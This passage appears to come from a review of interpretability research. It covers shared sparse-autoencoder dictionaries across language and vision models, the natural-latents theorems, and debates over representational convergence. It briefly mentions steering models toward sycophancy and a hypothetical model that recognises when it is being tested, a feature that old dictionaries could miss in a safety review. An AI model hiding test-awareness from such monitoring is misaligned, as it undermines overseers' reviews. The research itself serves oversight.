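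Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that methods like this share only the entry numbers, because each model keeps its own direction for a concept. Their gated-bottleneck SAE shares the directions too. A fixed random projection first gives every model's activations the same width, and a single encoder turns them into responses $z_i$ for model $i$. A learned gate $g$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each entry, divides the responses between a shared decoder and a private one:

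$$a'_i \approx (z_i \odot g)\,D^{\text{sh}} + \big(z_i \odot (1-g)\big)\,D_i^{\text{pr}}.$$

Here $a'_i$ is the projected activation and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The loss also has terms that decrease when the shared decoder reconstructs well by itself and when the models use the same shared entries on the same input.

On the three models that Thasarathan and colleagues used, Zhu and Luo's full system explained 60% of the variance and its shared decoder alone explained 54%. Of their three baselines, a separate SAE for each model explained 71%, a universal SAE 61%, and SPARC, an earlier joint method, 55%. Zhu and Luo also compare their 54% with the 20% and 41% that the universal SAE and SPARC achieved across models. That comparison favours their method, because those two baselines had to reconstruct one model from another model's responses, while the shared decoder uses the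 responses of the model it reconstructs.

The 54% also means that the models' responses on the shared entries must differ considerably. If all three had the same responses to an image, the shared decoder would give them the same reconstruction. Independent random projections leave their activations nearly at right angles, and the best single reconstruction of three equally long vectors at right angles is their average, which explains only a third of the variance. Zhu and Luo's retrieval test is further evidence that the responses differ. Using the shared reconstructions to find the same image in another model worked up to a hundred times better than chance, but still poorly in absolute terms until they trained an extra linear layer for the task.

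A common direction is not necessary for a common meaning anyway, since a model's coordinates are arbitrary. In this case, it isn't sufficient either.

Zhu and Luo added CLIP, an image-text model not used in the original training, by freezing the encoder, gate and shared decoder and training a new input projection and private decoder. The whole system explained 83% of the variance, and the shared part explained about 50%. Oddly, CLIP's overall score was higher than those of the original three models. If the 83% refers to the projected activations, the trainable projection may have discarded whatever was hard to reconstruct.

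### SharedSAE for language models

The most thorough test on language models comes from Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*. They trained one dictionary of 32,768 entries on Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with one to two billion parameters each. All four tokenizers differ, so the researchers aligned the text in the same way as Jiralerspong and Bricken. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, as in a universal SAE, but the models choose the active entries together. If $a_m$ is model $m$'s list of responses, the active entries are

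$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\Big).$$

Dividing by the length gives each model equal weight. Without this step, Gemma supplied 93% of the total because its activations are far larger. In half of the training steps, entries are chosen using only one model, picked at random, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available. The loss measures how well each model's responses reconstruct its own activation and, after rescaling, those of the other three.

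Ognev and colleagues trained the baselines on the same text. The table shows each method's average over the four models. Where the method allows it, one model chooses the dictionary entries. The last column shows how much of the model's predictive ability remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation, where 0 is no better than inserting the average activation and 1 is perfect.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Prediction preserved |
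|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

SharedSAE loses about 3% of the variance that separate SAEs explain. SPARC and the crosscoder score low largely because of Gemma, where both explain about a quarter of the variance. On the other three models they explain 68% to 75%, so the table overstates their disadvantage for models with activations of similar size.

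To add a model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the dictionary and train only a new encoder, decoder and offsets. They train these parts to use the same entries that the original models use for the same text. They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn. The left-out models reached an explained variance of 0.77 to 0.81, which is 94% to 96% of what the separate SAEs in the table achieve. The paper reports 97% to 98%, apparently because it divides by the scores of SAEs with less training. The method also worked for a chat version of Llama, for Hunyuan 1.8B from another developer, and for Qwen3.5 2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different form of attention.

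### A shared space underneath the dictionary

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) separate aligning the models from learning features. They first train a shared space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and another out of it, and all the models use the same two small networks. The training objective rewards reconstruction within and between models and pulls together different models' vectors for the same text. The researchers then freeze the space and train an ordinary SAE on the vectors in it.

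The original models were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B. Kim and colleagues added OLMo 2 7B later through its own pair of adapters, without using it to train the SAE. For each piece of held-out text, they compared the 32 entries active in one model with the 32 active in another. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.591 to 0.614 between the original models and 0.602 to 0.613 between OLMo and each of them. An overlap of 0.6 means about 24 of the 32 entries are the same. Random sets would overlap by about 0.001.

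OLMo's feature overlap with the other models follows largely from how it was added. Its adapter learned to reproduce the average of the other models' vectors, and similar vectors activate similar features in a fixed SAE. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears, but it still shows that a linear adapter can extract the necessary information from OLMo's activations and that the fit holds on new text.

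The drawback was a poorer reconstruction of OLMo's activations. Mapping them into the shared space and back preserved 73% of the variance, after normalisation, compared with 97% or more for the other models when each joined in the same way. OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, too many for the shared space to hold all their content. These figures measure only the adapters and exclude any error the SAE adds.

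Kim and colleagues also selected the models for compatibility. They fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama and kept the candidates whose mapped activations could usually be matched to the right text out of 4,096. Matching succeeded at least 90% of the time for every model they kept and at most 5% of the time for those they rejected. Their results therefore apply to models that already align well, and the size of the gap suggests that other models would not work at all.

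### From a shared index to a shared meaning

One of Ognev and colleagues' ablations, run on a smaller data set, shows that an entry can have the same index in several models without representing the same thing in each. They removed the part of the loss that rewards reconstructing the other models from each model's responses. The entries kept their shared indices and were still selected jointly across the models, and each model's own reconstruction was almost unchanged. But the variance explained from one model to another fell from 0.60 to 0.04. Selecting entries jointly also makes the models' responses correlate to some extent, whatever the entries represent.

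Better evidence that a feature means the same thing in every model would be that one description of it fits them all, that intervening on it has the same effect in each, or that the dictionary also works on a model that wasn't used to build it. The table lists the main evidence of each kind.

| Study | Descriptions | Interventions | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | – | Steering vectors moved through shared entries | – |
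| Thasarathan and colleagues | Inspection of images | – | – |
| Zhu and Luo | Inspection of images | On an added classifier | CLIP |
| Ognev and colleagues | Scored in four models | Same entry in four models | Left-out and new models |
| Kim and colleagues | Two example entries | On whole activations | OLMo |

Only Ognev and colleagues tested descriptions systematically. They had a language model describe each entry, then scored the description separately in each model. They kept the 17% of entries whose description scored at least 0.9 for clarity in at least one model. These descriptions averaged 0.85 for clarity across all the models. Descriptions that worked well in one model also tended to work well in the others, with correlations above 0.9 for three of the four scores.

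Entries that respond to particular words are the easiest to describe clearly, but they can transfer even if a model has learned little. Ognev and colleagues therefore also searched for more abstract entries, using pairs of texts that differ in one concept. Most candidates failed because their strongest examples shared a topic but not the concept. One that passed responds to the same kind of evaluation in two languages across all four models.

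The fourth score, faithfulness, measures an entry's effect on a model's output. Its correlation between models was much lower, at 0.37, and a separate measure of these effects gave 0.48. Strengthening the same entry usually pushed all four models towards the same concept, while entries that detect a single token had no steering effect in any of them. So an entry can detect the same thing in two models but affect their outputs differently. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only partial agreement in function.

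Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the shared entries as a group. They took a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama, found the shared entries whose Llama directions were most similar to it, and added up those entries' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. No single entry was close to the original vector (the highest cosine was 0.38), so the test shows that the two sets of directions correspond overall but doesn't establish what any one entry means.

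Zhu and Luo found that removing shared entries changed a classifier's answers, but they had trained that classifier themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how the original models use the entries. Kim and colleagues inserted one model's translated activation into another model, which then made the same next-token prediction as it normally would 72% to 88% of the time. This tests the shared space but doesn't isolate any SAE entry.

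Success with a later model is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the two language-model studies the new model learns to imitate the original ones, though imitation can't create information that the new model lacks. Ognev and colleagues found that, for the six abstract entries that passed their search, three models added later responded to the same passages as the original four, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.99. Attaching a model with random weights would be a useful control, because it would show how many entries any network can imitate without having learned the concept.

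### Labelling once and reusing the labels

At present, each new model needs its own SAE and a new set of descriptions. Public collections such as Gemma Scope already contain millions of entries. SharedSAE has as many parameters as four separate SAEs, but one set of descriptions serves every model. Attaching a model left out of training took less than 50 minutes on one graphics processor. In Kim and colleagues' system, 10,000 matched positions in ordinary text were enough to attach OLMo.

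Probes can carry over in the same way. Kim and colleagues trained probes for nine properties, such as refusal and sentiment, on the original four models in the shared space. Applied unchanged to OLMo, the probes had an average area under the curve of 0.959, compared with 0.966 on the original models. The bias probe was the weakest, at 0.853. In some of the data sets, as in Kim and Han's earlier study, the examples differ in format as well as in the property of interest, which inflates the average.

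The number of good descriptions available to reuse limits the saving. With one description per SharedSAE entry, only 17% of entries met the clarity threshold in any model. The share rose to 30% when Ognev and colleagues wrote a description for each model and kept the clearest. Even these descriptions were less clear on average in other models, so a researcher who relies on a particular entry should check it again in the new model.

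A frozen dictionary also has no entries for features that the original models did not represent. For example, if a new model has learned to recognise when someone is testing it and the older models had not, the old entries will either miss this feature or represent it as something else. Explained variance may hardly change, because the feature is active on few tokens. Such features may be the most important for a safety review. A researcher could keep the old labels for features the new model shares with the older ones, then train a few more entries on whatever the frozen dictionary fails to reconstruct.

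## Theoretical reasons to expect concepts to translate

A labelled dictionary is worth keeping only if the next model shares most of its concepts with earlier models. Experiments on existing models can't establish this for future ones, so researchers have looked for general reasons to expect it. A theorem about "natural latents" gives conditions under which a concept in one system must also be recoverable from another. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that capable models will converge on one way of representing the world.

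### Two conditions on a hidden variable

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose probabilistic models of the same data agree on the probability of every possible observation. Each agent explains the data with hidden variables, or latents, which may be completely different from the other's. In an example from the forum post *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of one loaded die, while Bob uses a big, complicated neural network. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

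Split the data into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the first 100 rolls and the next 100. Alice and Bob have to agree on the split. A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything the parts have in common:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

$\Lambda$ satisfies redundancy if either part alone determines it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

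The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is close to being a natural latent. It is redundant, because a physicist can measure it in either of two well-separated regions. It also mediates between the regions, because once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the motion of the molecules in one region from the motion of those in the other. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, but it probably doesn't mediate between them, because the patches also share the same lighting.

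### Why a mediating latent determines a redundant one

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any latent $\Lambda$ that satisfies mediation determines any latent $\Lambda'$ that satisfies redundancy. Suppose these conditions hold exactly. For any fixed value of $\Lambda$, the two parts of the data, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, and a quantity that is independent of itself can't vary. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda'$.

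If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. If both are natural, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in how their values are labeled.

The second theorem is that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee for every valid latent Bob might use. It assumes that her latent satisfies mediation, since otherwise a constant latent would trivially have the guarantee. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once $X_1$ is known, it gives no further information about $X_2$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must satisfy the redundancy condition, which requires it to be a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$.

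Exact natural latents are rare, because the two parts have to obey an exact equation, $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$, and have nothing else in common. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also prove an approximate version, with errors in bits. The mediation error $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that the parts still share once we know $\Lambda$. The redundancy error $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the most uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that can remain after seeing one part. Then

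$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where the left side is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains when we know $\Lambda$.

### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once we know the bias.

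Let $\Lambda'$ be the median of the first batch. The first batch determines $\Lambda'$ completely, and the second batch nearly always determines it too. Carol is in real doubt about $\Lambda'$ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. In that case she lacks up to one bit of information about $\Lambda'$. The exact calculation gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, so by the theorem the bias determines $\Lambda'$ to within about 0.12 bits.

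The bound is loose here. Once we know the bias, the second batch adds nothing about the first, so

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda, X_2) \le H(\Lambda' \mid X_2) = 0.058.$$

The true value is about 0.04 bits. The bound is useless for short batches. With nine flips per batch, the redundancy error is 0.55 bits, and twice that is 1.1 bits, more than the one bit the median contains. Wentworth and Lorell's bound also gets worse as the number of parts grows, so they recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

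Neither variable in the example is quite a natural latent. The median doesn't satisfy mediation, because two batches with a majority of heads still have similar proportions of heads. The bias doesn't satisfy redundancy exactly, because one batch reveals it only to within about 0.03. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth makes it recoverable in most cases, but the batches remain related even when the rounded value is known. If the first has 52% heads, the second is more likely to have 52% than 48%. Finer rounding weakens this relation but makes the rounded value harder to recover.

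### What the theorem leaves out

If an interpretability researcher finds activations in Bob's network that mediate between the first 100 rolls and the next 100, those activations must contain the die's bias, up to the errors. If the researcher instead finds directions whose values can be worked out from either set of 100 rolls alone, the bias must contain whatever those directions encode, which might be only how often the die lands on 1 or 2. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents this as a way to connect a network's internals to something a person already understands.

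The same reasoning applies to language. A reader can tell from either half of a document whether it is in French, so any activations that account for everything the halves share must contain that information. However, the theorem doesn't show that a network computes a variable for the language anywhere. A transformer's stored keys and values mediate between the halves in the same trivial way that $X_1$ does for Bob, so the theorem shows only that someone could work out the language from them, as they already could from the text.

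The result is more informative for Mamba, which must store everything it will use from the first half in a fixed-size state. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a similar reason to expect natural latents in other systems. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity should often end up representing it. They offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

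The theorem also doesn't show that the variable lies along a direction. Suppose a network has two activations, $u$ and $v$, each positive half the time, and the text is French exactly when their signs match. The pair determines whether the text is French, but a linear probe on $u$ and $v$ can get at most three of the four sign combinations right. Raising $u$ would push a text towards French when $v$ is positive and away from it when $v$ is negative, so no single direction stands for French. The linear identifiability result does give a linear map, but only for the final activations.

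Both results assume that the two systems make exactly the same predictions, which separately trained networks never do. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, everyday concepts such as cars and trees also probably involve several latents rather than a single natural one, and some of these are natural only once others are known.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of the events behind the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis goes further than strong universality, which covers only networks trained in similar ways.

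"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Every task a model has to perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain as the number of tasks grows. If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to reach it. And deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which should stop large ones from using their extra capacity in idiosyncratic ways.

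Huh and colleagues also work out an idealised case in which every event has exactly one image and one caption. A contrastive model, which learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from ones that don't, then ends up with vectors that satisfy

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c.$$

Here $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together, and $c$ is a constant. Because images and captions correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both. Subtracting each model's mean vector from its vectors removes the constant, so the two models have equal inner products. Sets of vectors with equal inner products differ only by a rotation or reflection, so in this world an orthogonal Procrustes map would align images and text perfectly.

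Real images and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that when two inputs carry different information, the information they share limits how similar their representations can be.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares two models by listing the inputs each model treats as most similar to a given input, then averaging the overlap between the two lists across all inputs. Among 78 vision models, the overlap was greater between those that performed well on more tasks. On 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models also overlapped more with vision models. The highest score between images and text was only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance, and the paper leaves open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

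### Scores that rise with model size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why similarity can appear to grow with model size. The first is that when activations have many dimensions compared with the number of inputs, even unrelated ones get a positive score on centered kernel alignment (CKA). The original image-text experiment had up to eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The second is that researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

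To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of images and captions and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and find the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, for instance, becomes 0.20.

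They applied this calibration to 204 pairs, each with a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for a score based on Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

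A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so the trend in CKA has weakened but not disappeared. Even a flat trend wouldn't show that models have different geometries, because small and large models could be equally similar.

The same inflation can affect other uses of CKA. In the study of single-language Goldfish models, for example, randomly paired sentences scored above zero, so part of the score for true translations is inflation. Murphy and Brostow, whose J-lens results are more recent evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, used a version of CKA that corrects for this.

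### Neighbours among millions

Shared neighbours may be weaker evidence than they seem. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, a fairly broad group. If a collection contains only a few cars, a car's nearest neighbours will be the other cars in both an image model and a language model. In a much larger collection, its nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose in the image model, but captions that name the same make in the language model.

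They enlarged the collection to 15 million image-text pairs, and the share of the ten nearest neighbours in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million, but the image and text models' lists of neighbours rarely overlap. Pairs of models of the same modality scored 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of both 1 million and 15 million. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of each collection instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew.

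Ordinary captions leave out details such as pose, so some of the disagreement between images and text could reflect missing information. Koepke and colleagues tested this with generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement rose with caption length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Even then, under representational similarity analysis (RSA), it reached only 51% to 58% of the level between two vision models. Under CKA, which depends mostly on the largest directions of variation, it reached 83% to 92%.

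Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share coarse structure but differ in fine structure, though their figures don't fully support this. For photographs within one ImageNet class, agreement between images and text reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models, about the same as the 84% for class averages. The low score arises when RSA ranks all distances together, so the modalities may differ mainly in the size of distances within classes relative to distances between classes.

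They also tested the predicted trend on 55 language models. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newest language models' agreement with vision models had levelled off. With measures closer to next-token prediction, the earlier trend partly continued.

The results are much more encouraging for transfer between language models. Distances between captions within ImageNet classes correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 across six language models, including ones from different families. These distances compare whole captions, so an individual feature could still be missing from one of the models. But the high correlations suggest that the criticism mostly concerns the step from text to images.

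### Concepts that depend on the task

A more basic objection is that there may be no single best representation to converge on. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, borrow the biological term "Umwelt" for the part of the world that an organism can sense and that matters to it. A bee sees ultraviolet but not red, because ultraviolet patterns on flowers help it survive. Humans would need a brain about ten times as large to process their whole visual field in as much detail as its centre. A network that recognises dog breeds and one that detects tumours likewise need different image features, and neither has a better model of the world.

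On this view, systems agree to the extent that their senses, goals, data and resources overlap. Bosch and colleagues allow that some concepts may be universal. Sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, so most animals may represent one. But the differences that remain should be systematic adaptations, whereas Bosch and colleagues take the Platonic view to imply that they are errors. As an example, they cite ordinary image classifiers, which tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. This difference recurs across many networks, so it can't be random noise.

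The best reply to the objection that representations depend on the training task is that a broad enough range of tasks removes the dependence on any one of them. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) presents a theorem to this effect. If the tasks together cover all the variables underlying the data, systems can converge on a shared representation even when energy or computation is limited. Such limits may even help by removing activity that no task requires. Huh and colleagues likewise restrict their argument to systems that perform many tasks well, and accept that a specialised system may use shortcuts with little connection to reality.

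This answers the objection about goals and resources better than the one about senses. No set of tasks can teach a bee about red light, because its eyes don't register it. Bosch and colleagues also expect that a bee with more brain capacity and data would still not develop human representations. They expect that even if one enormous model combined every point of view, only parts of it would resemble any particular system.

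Once Huh and colleagues allow that shared information limits agreement, the two sides make similar predictions about current models. They disagree about whether the remaining differences will shrink as models grow. One could test this by training several networks of different sizes on each of two tasks, using the same images for both. If the differences are errors, they should vary from network to network and shrink with size. If they come from the tasks, networks trained on the same task should share them, and they should persist in larger networks.

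Most comparisons of language models can't distinguish between the two views. The models all learn to predict human text, much of it from the same websites, and both views imply that such models will agree. Even the Goldfish models, which were trained on separate languages, learned from text by people describing much the same world.

### Reading a common vocabulary or translating each time

If the Platonic hypothesis is right, researchers could build one dictionary of concepts and reuse its labels. Each new model would still need its own map or encoder, because its coordinates are arbitrary, but more concepts should have counterparts as models improve. If Bosch and colleagues are right, a dictionary is reliable only for models with similar data and goals. Researchers would have to redo the translation for a model trained differently, and should expect some of its concepts to have no equivalent.

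The natural latent theorem covers some concepts and not others. If a property can be read from many separate parts of the data, as a document's language can, then activations that mediate between those parts must contain it. The theorem does not guarantee this for a property that appears in only one place, such as irony in a single sentence. Even where the guarantee holds, a researcher has to find the property in each model, and a fitted map can miss it, as happened with Greek in the two Gemma 2 models.

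When a feature has no match in another model, a researcher who holds the Platonic view would first suspect a poor map, an unstable dictionary or a model that is still too weak. On the Umwelt view, the feature may be a real result of how its own model was trained, and therefore worth studying.
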